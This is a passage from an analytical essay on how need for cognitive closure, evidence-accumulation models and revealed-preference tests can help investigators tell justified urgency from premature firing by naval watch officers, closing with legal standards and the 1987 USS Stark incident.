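Other evidence favours constant boundaries. Hawkins and colleagues (2015) mostly found support for them in what Bhui describes as the most comprehensive comparison of data sets up to then, and Voskuilen and colleagues agreed the following year. But the best model varied between data sets, and Hawkins and colleagues found falling boundaries in monkeys. Monkeys usually complete thousands of practice trials before an experiment begins, so training may explain some of the difference between species.

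Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Response times include non-decision time, such as the time taken to press a key. If a model assumes more non-decision time, the decision must have come earlier, when a falling boundary was higher. Different combinations of non-decision time and boundary shape can therefore fit the same data almost equally well. In recent simulations, researchers generated data from known falling boundaries but could not reliably recover the boundaries from choices and response times, even with 1,000 trials per person. When they added a noisy measurement of non-decision time for each trial, they could recover one common boundary shape from as few as 100 trials.

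The same researchers took such measurements from recordings of brain activity in two existing experiments. In the first, 26 people judged which of two patches had the higher contrast. In the second, 25 people judged moving dots shown for 1.5 seconds. Most participants in both appeared to lower their boundaries during a decision, even when the instructions stressed accuracy. Telling people to hurry lowered the starting boundary in both experiments but made the boundary fall faster only in the first.

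This is the best evidence so far that people's boundaries fall in ordinary laboratory tasks, but it rests on two data sets and on the researchers' choice of which events in the recordings mark the start and end of a decision. The models also allowed a boundary to fall or stay level but never to rise. Accepting less evidence as time passes seems to be common among people who have no particular wish for closure, so if an officer fired on less evidence late in an engagement, that gives an investigator only weak evidence that the officer wanted closure.

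### Need for closure as a lower boundary

In these models, people with a high need for closure should have boundaries close to the starting point. Two experiments in Australia tested this by comparing people's boundaries with their scores on a need-for-closure questionnaire.

For the first study, the researchers recruited 49 people and excluded two whose answers were close to guesswork, leaving 47. Participants rated 41 statements about themselves on a seven-point scale. They also made 416 decisions about whether a flickering square of black and white pixels was mostly light or mostly dark. The light squares were 53 percent white on average and the dark ones 47 percent. In half of the blocks, the instructions told participants to go quickly and not worry about a few extra mistakes, and in the other half to be careful even if that meant being slow.

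The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for "light" and evidence for "dark" build up separately, and whichever total reaches the boundary first determines the answer. Under speed instructions, people with higher closure scores had lower boundaries (correlation −0.32) and answered faster (correlation −0.29). Under accuracy instructions, the correlation between closure scores and boundaries was only −0.05. Closure scores did not correlate reliably with any other quantity in the model, including how fast evidence built up and how long people took to see the square and press the key.

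A correlation of −0.32 means that closure scores account for about a tenth of the variation in people's boundaries. The estimate is also imprecise, since with 47 participants the data are compatible with values from about −0.56 to −0.04. The contrast between the two kinds of instruction is even less certain. The researchers had not predicted it, and finding a reliable correlation in one condition but not the other does not by itself show that the two correlations differ. The researchers suggest that people told to be careful fall back on their own habits, which vary so much that they could hide any effect of closure.

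The second experiment used moving dots at four levels of difficulty and asked everyone to answer quickly. It recruited 153 students but excluded 23 for making too many errors on the easiest trials and another 23 for answering too slowly. Among the remaining 107, the correlation between closure scores and boundaries was −0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. Excluding slow responders could have weakened the result, since the theory predicts that people with a low need for closure will be slow.

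Roughly pooling the second experiment with the speed condition of the first gives a correlation of about −0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation between people. This probably overstates the relationship, because it leaves out the accuracy condition, where there was almost none.

#### The joint model

The researchers also fitted a model that uses the questionnaire to set each person's boundary:

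boundary = y + k / closure score

Here y is the same for everyone, and k measures how strongly closure scores affect the boundary. A positive k means that people with higher scores have lower boundaries. The estimate of k was positive under speed instructions in both experiments. The researchers took this as support for a link between closure scores and boundaries even in the second experiment, where the simple correlation had been unreliable.

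They ruled out negative values of k in advance, which made it almost impossible for its 99 percent interval to reach zero. Yet one of their arguments is that the interval excluded zero. The interval excluded zero even when they shuffled the closure scores at random among participants, which removed any real link.

A better measure is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if k is above zero than if k is exactly zero. In the first experiment it was over 2 million under speed instructions, compared with 1.25 for the shuffled scores. In the second it was 6.2, ranging from about 2 to 8 depending on what the researchers assumed about k beforehand. The second experiment therefore provided a little more evidence than one of the crew's threat-like looks, which has a likelihood ratio of 4.

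The researchers also compared the closure model with one that gave everyone the same boundary and one that gave each person a separate boundary. In the second experiment, the closure model improved on the fit of the shared-boundary model by only about 2 percent as much as separate boundaries did, which is consistent with a very small correlation. In the first experiment, the figure was 88 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of −0.32. Some of that improvement may have come from how the models' other parameters adjusted to the data. The model with separate boundaries fitted best in both experiments, so people's boundaries differ for reasons that the questionnaire doesn't capture.

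The second experiment mixed easy and very hard trials. Falling boundaries are most useful in such a mix, but the model assumed constant ones, which the researchers mention as a possible reason for the weaker result. If people with a high need for closure start with ordinary boundaries but lower them quickly, a model with constant boundaries could miss much of the effect.

### Difficulty, reward and risk

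Need for closure may also change how people respond to a situation. In *Need for Cognitive Closure Modulates How Perceptual Decisions Are Affected*, Viola, Tosoni and colleagues (2015) gave the questionnaire to 373 people and invited some with low, medium and high scores to judge moving dots. They adjusted the difficulty for each of the 55 people they kept in the study. Two thirds of the trials were easy enough for the person to get about three in four right, and the rest were so ambiguous that the person was equally likely to answer left or right. When the dots were red, a right answer won 30 points and a wrong one lost 30, and when they were green, nothing was at stake.

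People with low need-for-closure scores took longer overall. They slowed down when the dots were ambiguous but not when points were at stake. People with high scores slowed down for points but not for ambiguity, and those with medium scores slowed down for both. Both interactions were only just statistically reliable.

Viola and colleagues interpret longer response times as greater effort, and conclude that people with a high need for closure make less effort unless there is a reward for it. But the extra time that low scorers took on the ambiguous trials can also be read as mostly wasted, because watching for longer could hardly improve anyone's answer. Judged by reward rate, the high scorers did better by answering without delay. They couldn't have known before a trial that the dots would be uninformative, but a long wait without a clear impression would have suggested it. Answering quickly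 can be the best policy on such trials, even when the motive is a wish for closure.

The study measured response times without fitting an accumulation model, so the high scorers may have had lower boundaries or may have stopped paying attention to ambiguous dots. Its findings on difficulty do match earlier ones. *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008), by Roets and colleagues, reports that need for closure and task difficulty interact in their effect on effort, whether the need for closure is created by time pressure and noise or is a personality trait. According to Viola and colleagues, only people with a low need for closure tried harder when the task became more difficult.

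Time pressure seems to affect people with a high need for closure less than others. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *The effects of cognitive closure need and time pressure*, gave 91 college students the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a simulated balloon earns more money but may burst it and lose what the balloon has earned. Students with a low need for closure took fewer risks under time pressure than without it, while time pressure made no reliable difference for those with a high need. Students with a high need for closure may already behave much as others do under time pressure, but the experiment can't confirm this, because a person may stop pumping out of impatience or fear of a burst.

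Schumpe, Brizi and colleagues (2017), in *Need for Cognitive Closure decreases risk taking*, found that people with a high need for closure took fewer risks in the same balloon task. They also preferred smaller rewards that were certain or came sooner. Stopping early is the safe option in the balloon task, but a crew that stops looking early has to either fire or dismiss the contact, and both are risky. The finding therefore doesn't imply that people with a high need for closure would be slow to fire.

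### Seizing and freezing leave different traces

None of these studies tests all of Kruglanski and Webster's theory, which involves both urgency (seizing) and permanence (freezing). In an evidence-accumulation model, urgency corresponds to a lower decision threshold, and permanence corresponds to giving too little weight to later evidence against the answer already chosen.

In the invented example, suppose threats and harmless contacts are equally common, and an officer gives an answer and then gets three more looks at a contact. An officer who updates properly changes the answer if all the looks together now favour the other one, while an officer who has frozen ignores the new looks.

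| Lead at which the officer answers | Later looks | Average looks before answering | First answers wrong | Changes of mind | Final answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Taken into account | 2.9 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| 1 | Taken into account | 1 | 20% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| 2 | Ignored | 2.9 | 5.9% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 1 | Ignored | 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Urgency alone makes the officer faster, less accurate and more likely to change the answer later, because a hasty answer is more often wrong and takes less evidence to overturn. Permanence alone leaves the speed and accuracy of the first answer unchanged but prevents the officer from correcting it. An officer with both tendencies is fast, often wrong and never changes the answer. We can therefore tell a hurried officer from a closed-minded one by whether they change their answer, even if both fire at the same moment.

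Freezing can also begin before a person answers. Suppose an officer forms an opinion on the first look, waits for a lead of two before reporting it, and disregards every look that contradicts it. This officer always reports what the first look suggested, so 20 percent of the answers are wrong. But the officer takes 3.0 looks on average, almost the same as an unbiased officer who waits for a lead of two and is wrong 5.9 percent of the time. Timing the two officers would therefore show almost no difference between them.

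The frozen officer's mistakes would be concentrated in slow decisions. When the first look is right, another look usually confirms it quickly, but when it is wrong, the officer waits through contrary looks until another misleading one turns up. Answers after two looks are right 94 percent of the time, and answers after five looks only 20 percent. This pattern is easy to mistake for a falling boundary, which also makes slow answers less accurate. Measuring only how accuracy changes with time therefore can't show whether people required less evidence or ignored some of what they saw.

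The experiments on closure have measured response times well and errors to some extent. The Australian researchers used both to estimate boundaries, and their results weakly support urgency. They found no reliable link between closure scores and how quickly evidence built up for the right or the wrong answer. Such a link might have been a sign of freezing before the answer, but with 47 people in the first experiment, they could have missed a moderate one. The experiments on dots, pixels and balloons counted only the participant's first answer in each trial, so they didn't measure changes of mind. We therefore have some evidence that people with a high need for closure stop looking sooner in quick visual tasks, but no evidence from accumulation models on whether they are less willing to reconsider.

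### From dots to missiles

Like a student judging dots in an experiment, a watch officer has noisy evidence that improves with time. The experiments show that people can adjust how much evidence they require when the instructions, rewards or pace of a task change. Officers can very probably do the same, but the numbers measured in the experiments are much less likely to apply to them.

A crew shouldn't aim to maximize reward rate, because it can't make up for a disastrous error by handling more contacts. So the finding that people are too cautious in fast laboratory tasks doesn't mean that crews wait too long before firing.

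The prior also differs. In most of these tasks both answers are equally likely, so a person with low boundaries makes both kinds of error equally often. On a ship, low boundaries tend to favour whichever answer the officer already thought more likely. Suppose an officer starts out thinking there is a 0.2 probability that a contact is a threat, and normally wants odds of 16 to 1 before deciding either way. The officer will dismiss the contact after one reassuring look, but will treat it as a threat only after three threat-like looks in a row. If the wish for an answer lowers the requirement to 4 to 1, the officer will dismiss the contact without looking, because the odds are already 4 to 1 against a threat. In this case, a higher need for closure produces missed attacks and no wrongful shots.

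Laboratory shoot/don't-shoot tasks come closer to the crew's decision. A figure appears on a screen holding a gun or something harmless, and the participant must quickly press one of two keys. A researcher can use a diffusion model to test whether someone who shoots unarmed figures started closer to the "shoot" boundary, had boundaries that were too close together, or misread the object. Need for closure predicts boundaries that are close together, which would also lead the participant to spare more armed figures. A simulated surveillance task, with several contacts to classify before a deadline, would add the competition for time that a crew faces. But participants aren't in danger in these tasks either, so the tasks can't reproduce the fear of being hit.

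Higher stakes could increase or reduce the effect of a need for closure. In Viola and colleagues' experiment, people with a high need for closure slowed down when they could win or lose points, which suggests that they might take more care when deciding whether to fire. But the participants were competing for a 10-euro bonus and were in no danger. The conditions of a real attack could strengthen the need for closure itself.

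Even if the laboratory correlation of −0.18 between need for closure and the amount of evidence people require held on a ship, it would predict individual officers' behavior poorly. About 43 percent of officers whose need for closure was one standard deviation above average would still require more evidence than the average officer. A navy that used the questionnaire to choose who may give the order to fire would reject many careful people and accept many hasty ones. A captain's high score would also give an investigator almost no reason to revise an opinion about why that captain fired.

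## Tests that separate justified urgency from premature closure

An investigator can learn more about why an officer fired from what the officer did, what evidence was available and how much time was left than from a questionnaire. Four tests use this information, and none relies on how quickly the officer fired.

### Does the demand for evidence follow the time and the costs?

The evidence a crew needs before firing should depend on the time left, the harm from each kind of error and the quality of the sensors, not on how hot the operations room is. To check whether an officer meets this standard, an investigator needs many of that officer's decisions, made under conditions that vary the time left separately from fatigue and discomfort.

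Suppose one threat-like look at a contact has raised an officer's estimate of the probability that it is a fast missile from 0.2 to 0.5. In the missile example, the officer should fire at 17 seconds, when another look would lose a shot, but should look again at 12 seconds, when it would not. An officer who fires just as readily at 12 seconds is not responding to the time left. If an officer waits when rested but fires when tired, fatigue is affecting how much evidence the officer requires.

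That still may not be a mistake. A tired officer may read the display less well, and when each look is less informative, it makes sense to take fewer of them. The investigator therefore has to measure both how well the officer reads the evidence and how much evidence the officer requires. The drift diffusion model can estimate these separately, as the drift rate and the distance between the boundaries.

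This separation can overturn an obvious explanation. *A Diffusion Model Analysis of Magnitude Comparison in Children* gives the example of older adults, whose slower answers researchers had attributed to a general slowing of thought. Ratcliff and colleagues found that slower movements and greater caution explained them better. The opposite mistake would be to assume that an officer who speeds up when the stakes rise has become less cautious. The officer may be concentrating harder, since *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* reports that reward can make people both faster and more accurate.

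### Was there a check worth making?

A crew commits too early if it skips a check that could have changed its action and was worth more than the delay. To apply this test, an investigator needs to know which checks were available at that moment, how informative each one was and how long it would have taken. The test can identify a premature shot but cannot explain why the crew fired too early.

An investigator who values checks one at a time may wrongly conclude that none is worth making. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) describes a result by the economists Radner and Stiglitz that a small amount of information is almost always worth nothing because it is too weak to change the choice. Suppose a crew with a perfect interceptor puts the probability of a threat at 0.6 and will fire if that probability is above 0.2. One reassuring look would be worthless because it would lower the probability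 only to 0.27, and the crew would still fire. Two reassuring looks would lower it to 0.09, and the crew would hold fire. If the cost of delay is ignored, planning to take two looks reduces the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.24.

Tests should also measure the value of extra time, since people may gain a lot from one more second and little from the next. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* reports that people comparing faces were less accurate with a target of one second than with two or four, and that the effect accounted for about a tenth of their errors. A navy could run the same kind of trial with radar tracks.

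People also misjudge the value of information even when they have no particular wish for closure. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) asked participants either to choose between uncertain options immediately or to wait for more information. Participants gathered too much information when they needed little, and not enough when they needed a lot. An earlier version (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019) estimated that these errors cost them between 10 and 25 percent of their potential earnings.

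Descamps and colleagues show that random errors in comparing the options can explain the pattern. Someone who should take ten looks has many chances to stop too soon, while someone who should take none can only err by looking too much. An officer who skips a useful check in a long, difficult identification may therefore have made a random error. The omission would suggest a wish for closure only if the officer skipped more checks than others do in the same scenario.

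*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) also found that participants in a school-choice experiment tended to acquire too little information, although the shortfall fell just short of statistical significance in one of the three versions. The researchers measured curiosity by asking what participants would pay for information when they had no chance of admission and so could not use it. A navy could adapt this by offering officers information that could no longer affect the outcome. Officers who wanted it would show that they valued an answer for its own sake.

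#### Treating the choice as now or never

A crew can also skip a useful check because it compares only firing and holding fire and forgets that it could look again. In the missile example, a crew that makes this error at 17 seconds fires whenever its belief is above 0.216, although the remaining look raises the correct threshold to 0.364. The crew can also dismiss a contact too early. At a belief of 0.15, it dismisses the contact with an expected loss of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for looking again.

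One test is to give a crew two scenarios that differ only in whether it can take another look. A crew that mistakenly treats the choice as now or never will behave the same way in both. A crew that wants to end the uncertainty might too, but a reminder that there is time for another look should help the first crew more.

*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) analyses a choice between two rewards when one has an uncertain value and neither can be claimed instantly. Delay is often best when the rewards are hard to tell apart and further observation has little downside. If getting closer gives a better view, approaching the uncertain reward can be best even when it currently seems slightly worse. A crew that sends a fighter towards a contact may likewise be trying to identify it, so an investigator should not treat every move towards a contact as a commitment to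 attack it.

### Did the crew keep revising after it acted?

Investigators can most easily detect closure of belief after a launch, if contrary evidence arrives while the crew can still abort. They need to know what the crew believed at launch, what it saw afterwards and when it could no longer abort. A crew that keeps updating its belief in the threat will abort once that belief falls below the firing threshold.

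The belief at launch matters because an officer who ignores reassuring evidence can act the same way as one who weighs it correctly and still has reason to continue. Suppose two officers, each with a firing threshold of 0.2, launch an interceptor, see two reassuring looks and let it run. The first launched at a belief of 0.5, which should have fallen to 0.06, so that officer should have aborted. The second launched at 0.9, which should have fallen only to 0.36, so that officer was right to continue.

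An officer may also miss the new evidence because another contact needs attention. Eye-tracking can record whether the officer looked at the relevant part of the display. Conversely, an officer may abort without changing any belief, for example because a standing order requires it when a transponder replies. Asking the officer for a new probability estimate would help distinguish following the order from revising a belief.

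Passing this test does not make the original shot a good one, because an officer may fire far too early and still correct the error on the next look.

### Did confidence fit the evidence or the action?

An officer who fires when 50 percent sure there is a threat should still be 50 percent sure immediately afterwards if no new evidence has arrived. If the officer then says they are 95 percent sure, firing has probably changed the belief. Testing for this requires an estimate just before the decision, another just after it, and a record of any evidence that arrived in between.

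That record is hard to get because evidence that arrives while the officer is giving the order may come too late to influence the shot but in time to justify a higher second estimate. A navy could control for this by having a second officer watch the same display without deciding anything. If only the first officer's confidence rises at launch, new evidence is unlikely to explain the rise.

A separate test is whether an officer's probability estimates are right on average. Of all the contacts the officer gives a 0.7 probability of being a threat, about seven in ten should turn out to be one. The test needs many contacts, and it can mislead if the officer inflates the estimate because a miss would be terrible. The investigator should therefore ask separately how likely an attack is and whether the crew should fire.

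### Inverse optimal stopping

Most of these checks require the investigator to know what evidence the officer had. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) gives a formal test that works without this knowledge. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a decision-maker's goals from its behaviour, and one intended use is to infer the goals of an adversary's radar. In the paper, the decision-maker keeps making observations until it is ready to choose an action, so the problem is one of inverse optimal stopping.

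The investigator records what each contact really was and what the officer finally did, over many trials in at least two conditions, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call "environments". The losses from errors must differ between conditions, but the base rate, the sensors and the penalty for looking must stay the same. The investigator then checks whether any set of losses would make the officer's behaviour optimal across all the conditions.

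The stopping test uses revealed preference, a method from economics for inferring what people want from what they choose. For example, a shopper who buys apples when pears are cheaper and pears when apples are cheaper is not consistently choosing the preferred fruit. The test consists of two families of inequalities and rests on a 2015 theorem by Caplin and Dean, which extends this reasoning to people who also choose how much information to gather.

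**No improving action switches (NIAS)** checks each condition separately. Suppose 30 percent of the contacts an officer lets pass are threats, with the usual losses of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss. Letting them pass gives an average loss of 1.2, whereas firing at all of them would have given 0.7. The behaviour fails the test because switching to firing would have reduced the average loss, whatever the officer saw.

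**No improving attention cycles (NIAC)** compares the conditions. A policy here is the officer's way of gathering evidence and deciding when to stop. If the officer is choosing well, no exchange of policies between conditions can reduce the total loss from errors. For two conditions, the inequality is

L₁(policy 1) + L₂(policy 2) ≤ L₁(policy 2) + L₂(policy 1)

where L₁(policy 2) is the expected loss from errors in condition 1 if the officer gathers evidence as in condition 2 and then takes the best action on it.

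The price of looking does not appear in the inequality. Suppose policy 1 adds K₁ through looking and policy 2 adds K₂. If each policy is the better one for its own condition, then

L₁(policy 1) + K₁ ≤ L₁(policy 2) + K₂

L₂(policy 2) + K₂ ≤ L₂(policy 1) + K₁

Adding the two lines cancels K₁ and K₂, because the officer uses each policy once whether or not they are exchanged. The investigator can therefore test the behaviour without knowing how much the officer minds waiting. With three or more conditions, the test also checks exchanges that rotate the policies among the conditions. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that NIAC is a special case of the rule economists use to check that a shopper's choices don't form a cycle.

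#### An officer who fails

Suppose an officer classifies contacts in a simulator, where half are threats and each look has the usual reliability. Either kind of error loses 1 point in a calm condition and 4 points in a tense condition with alarms sounding. Contacts approach at the same speed in both. The officer waits until one answer leads by two in the calm condition, but accepts the first answer in the tense one.

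| | Calm condition | Tense condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks | 2.9 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Wrong decisions | 5.9% | 20% | |
| Expected loss from errors | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Expected loss from errors with the policies exchanged | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Swapping the policies would halve the loss without adding any looks, so the officer's behaviour fails NIAC. It passes NIAS because the officer always chooses the more probable answer given the evidence, so the fault is in when the officer stops looking.

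We can also express the failure in terms of the loss that each look adds. Waiting for a lead of two is the better policy in the calm condition only if that loss is less than about 0.07. Taking the first answer is better in the tense condition only if the loss is more than 0.29. No single value satisfies both, so if the officer was choosing well in both conditions, the loss per look must have become at least four times as large for the officer when the alarms sounded. The contacts were no faster, so the time available cannot explain the increase. Discomfort or a wish for an answer could, but the test cannot distinguish between them.

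If the contacts in the tense condition had been faster, the failure would not have been evidence of premature closure, because an extra look really would have been riskier. A navy would therefore need to vary the stakes separately from the time available.

People usually pass NIAC in ordinary laboratory tasks. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red. A right answer won 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each of which added one percentage point to their chance of a cash prize. Participants were right 67 percent of the time for 5 points and 71 percent for 40. Swapping those accuracy rates would gain them about 0.2 points on average in the 5-point condition but lose them 1.6 in the 40-point condition, so their behaviour passes NIAC.

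These figures pool all participants' choices, which can hide individuals who fail. Still, they suggest that people tend to take more care when more depends on the answer, so an officer who does the reverse would be unusual. Caplin and colleagues also propose ways to measure, with a stricter test, how much someone could gain by switching policies. A similar measure for NIAC would distinguish a trivial failure from one that doubles an officer's losses.

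#### What passing proves

An officer can pass this test and still have chosen badly. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy compare each policy only with those the same person used in other conditions, because the investigator never sees the other possible policies. The test can therefore detect haste that varies in the wrong direction between conditions, but it misses haste that is constant. If the officer in the example had taken the first answer in both conditions, swapping the two identical policies would change nothing, and the officer would pass no matter how valuable a second look was.

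The test also becomes too easy to pass if the investigator can choose the losses freely. The officer in the example would pass if the investigator assumed that errors mattered four times as much in the calm condition as in the tense one. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, notes that a constant payoff, the same for every action, always satisfies both families of inequalities. One remedy is to require the inequalities to hold by a minimum margin. A navy can do better by setting the scores itself and telling the officers what they are.

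If the navy also controls the evidence, it can calculate the best policy by backward induction and compare the officer's decisions with it. This comparison would reveal constant haste. The formal test is most useful when the investigator can't tell what the officer noticed, such as when an experienced operator recognises something in a track that the recorded data don't capture.

#### How many trials it takes

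With few trials, a good officer may fail through bad luck and a poor one may pass. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy set limits on both risks. For an officer whose data fail, they prove that

P(the officer is in fact optimal) ≤ g × exp(−ε / S)

where ε is the smallest change to the observed frequencies, measured in squared differences, that would make the data pass. S adds up 1 divided by the number of trials, over each type of contact in each condition, and g is a factor that also depends on the numbers of trials. The exponential term shrinks quickly as trials accumulate or as the data get further from passing. A matching formula limits the risk that an officer who passes is not optimal. Both assume that the investigator starts with even odds on whether the officer is optimal.

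The proof also requires enough data for the formulas to apply. In a simulation with 100 conditions, that took about 1,000 trials per condition. All the numerical examples use simulated decision-makers, so the method's performance on tired people is still unknown.

In the two-condition example, comparing error rates directly takes far less data. The exchange reduces the total loss only if the officer makes more errors in the tense condition. With about 85 contacts in each condition, an ordinary statistical test would detect the difference between error rates of 5.9 and 20 percent four times in five. If the error rate in the tense condition were only 10 percent, the test would need nearly 700 contacts in each condition to do as well. A navy could therefore identify severe haste in one officer within a few days of simulator work, but it could detect mild haste only in a group of officers.

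### What behaviour cannot settle

These tests require repeated decisions, but most real investigations begin with only one. Krishnamurthy points out that the inequalities hold trivially when there is a single condition, because nothing contradicts whatever harm the investigator assumes delay would cause.

Even unlimited observation of a person's behaviour cannot by itself reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a person's goals and a "planner", the process that turns those goals into actions. They prove that any goals can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A captain who fires early may rightly think delay is dangerous, or may want to be accurate but be impulsive.

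Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify a captain's goals either. A captain who wants to be hit and reliably chooses the worst way of achieving it behaves exactly like one who wants to survive and chooses well. The first description is hardly more complicated, since it just reverses both the goals and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can infer goals only by adding assumptions that we cannot get from behaviour.

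Inverse optimal stopping makes such an assumption, because it tests whether the officer minimises an expected loss to which further looking adds at a constant rate. If the officer's decisions fail the test, some part of this assumption is false, but the test may not show which. In a simulator, known scores and speeds narrow the possibilities considerably. But an officer who fears a reprimand for letting a missile through may weigh errors differently from the way the on-screen score does.

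#### A wrong prior can look like haste

Suppose an intelligence briefing convinces an officer that half of all contacts are threats when the true figure is 1 in 20. One look that suggests a threat raises the officer's estimate of the probability to 0.8, and the officer fires. Someone who knows the true base rate would estimate 0.17 and might conclude that the officer fired on almost no evidence. The officer used the evidence correctly but started from a false base rate.

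In the diffusion model, a wrong prior moves the starting point but not the boundaries. A misinformed officer should therefore be slow to dismiss harmless contacts, whereas an officer who wants any answer should be as quick to dismiss them as to identify threats. The investigator can check this only by examining the contacts the officer did not fire at, which rarely receive attention.

Both explanations can be true at once. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* cites early studies in which time pressure made people rely more on what they already knew and less on new information. An officer under pressure might stick to the briefing for that reason. A navy could test this by correcting the briefing halfway through an exercise and seeing whether the officer adjusts.

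Doubt about the prior can also cause early stopping. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) models someone who does not trust any single set of odds and prepares for the worst case. Compared with someone with a definite prior, this person tends to look too long when uncertainty is modest but may stop too soon when it is high. An officer facing an entirely unfamiliar contact might therefore stop early out of caution.

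### Judging the decision by its outcome

Investigators usually know how a decision turned out, and this affects how they judge it. In 1988 the psychologists Baron and Hershey showed that people rate the same decision as better when it turns out well than when it turns out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a preregistered replication of their first experiment. In a typical version, participants read about a surgeon who decides to operate. Some learn that the patient survived and others that the patient died, and everyone then rates the decision.

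*Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* argues that reviewers should consider only the information that the decision-maker "had (or failed to obtain)" and how the person used it. If a captain fires too soon and the contact turns out to be an airliner, an investigator should disregard that discovery. But the investigator should still ask why nobody checked the flight schedule, if there was time, because that is information the captain failed to obtain.

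If a crew's reasoning is unknown, the outcome gives a little information about it. In quiet waters, 55 percent of the shots fired by a crew with the best criterion hit harmless contacts, compared with 78 percent for a crew that sets its criterion at the midpoint and so fires too readily. Learning that a shot hit a harmless aircraft therefore favours the hypothesis that the crew fires too readily by a likelihood ratio of only 0.78 / 0.55, or about 1.4. An investigator who began at even odds should raise the probability of that hypothesis to 59 percent. Most people would probably raise it much further after seeing the wreckage.

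Hindsight also distorts the evidence. *Complexity in simulation-based education* describes how people who review a training session tend to emphasise whatever fits the known ending and play down what might have led elsewhere, without realising it. After a wrongful shot, reviewers focus on the one reassuring look and play down the three threat-like ones, which can make the crew appear to have ignored evidence that was weak at the time. Hindsight can also alter the crew's own memory of how confident it was, so confidence estimates collected after the outcome is known are nearly useless.

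A navy can reduce both problems by giving reviewers a record that stops at the moment of firing. It can also measure how much knowing the outcome of a shot biases reviewers' verdicts on the decision to fire. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Teovanović and colleagues measured this bias by having people judge ten decisions, then judge them again a week later with different outcomes.

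### The simulator data a navy would need

A useful exercise would change one thing at a time and compare each officer's responses across versions. The predictions below are for two extreme types, and most officers will fall between them.

| Change in the simulator | Officer who follows the time and the costs | Officer who wants the uncertainty to end |
|---|---|---|
| The missile is slower, so another look loses no shots | Takes the look | Fires as early as before |
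| Each false alarm loses more points | Requires more evidence before firing | Changes little |
| The room is hot and noisy, but the display is as easy to read | Changes little | Stops looking sooner, whether to fire or to dismiss |
| Two reassuring looks arrive after a launch at a belief of 0.5 | Aborts | Lets the interceptor run |

For each contact, the simulator should log what the display showed, which checks the officer requested and declined, and the times of the decision, the launch and any abort. It should also record the officer's probability estimates before and after the decision. Asking for an estimate may make officers more careful, so a random half of the trials should omit the question. The navy would need data on every contact that officers dismissed, as well as those they fired on.

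A test needs many contacts when the base rate of threats is low. To see 100 threats in one condition, an officer needs 200 contacts if half are threats, but 2,000 if the rate is a realistic 1 in 20. Raising the rate saves time, but it also gives officers good reason to fire sooner. The navy should therefore tell them the rate and judge their decisions against it. It should also run some sessions at the realistic rate, because an officer who has sat through hours of harmless traffic may respond differently to the first real threat.

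A simulator, like the laboratory tasks, puts nobody in danger, so an officer who passes every test ashore could still fire too early at sea. Ships could log the same data during real alerts, including the many that end without a shot. Those records would be too few and too varied for the formal test, but they would show whether officers under real threat still use the time they have.

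## Five real alarms judged by the time and evidence available

A court judges a commander by what he knew or could have found out in time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated part of northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to follow his retreat. In hindsight, the destruction served no military purpose. The judges still acquitted him on that charge because the danger could honestly have seemed urgent to him at the time.

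Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out how careful a commander must be. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 extends this to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. For operations at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses.

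The rules on doubt do not specify a probability. Read literally, they would forbid firing at a possible airliner while any doubt remained, and a crew with imperfect sensors always has some doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on doubtful persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Even under that reading, a crew that fires at what it believes is probably an airliner would struggle to defend the decision. In the invented example, a crew with no time for another look should fire if it puts the probability that the contact is hostile above 0.2, so minimising expected losses can conflict with presuming that a contact is civilian. The conflict disappears only if a false alarm is considered at least as bad as a miss.

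Article 57 fits the theory better. It requires feasible checks, and a check is feasible if the crew can make it and still stop the missile. It also requires the crew to call off a mistaken attack, so they must keep revising their judgment after launch.

The treaty did not bind the commanders in any of these five cases. The United States and Iran have never ratified it, and the Soviet Union did so only in 1989. Many states regard its main rules as customary law that binds everyone, but the United States long disputed the presumption in cases of doubt. The articles also protect civilians, not a navy's own jets, but they are still a useful description of reasonable care.

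### USS Stark, 1987

The American frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, when an Iraqi jet flew towards it. An American radar plane had tracked the jet for about an hour, and the ship's own radar picked it up roughly ten minutes before the first missile hit.

The crew knew the jet was Iraqi. Iraqi pilots often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran and had not attacked an American warship, so the base rate for such an attack was low. But this pilot turned towards the ship, whose equipment detected the jet's radar. Both are more likely if a pilot is preparing to fire. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, the watch missed the turn.

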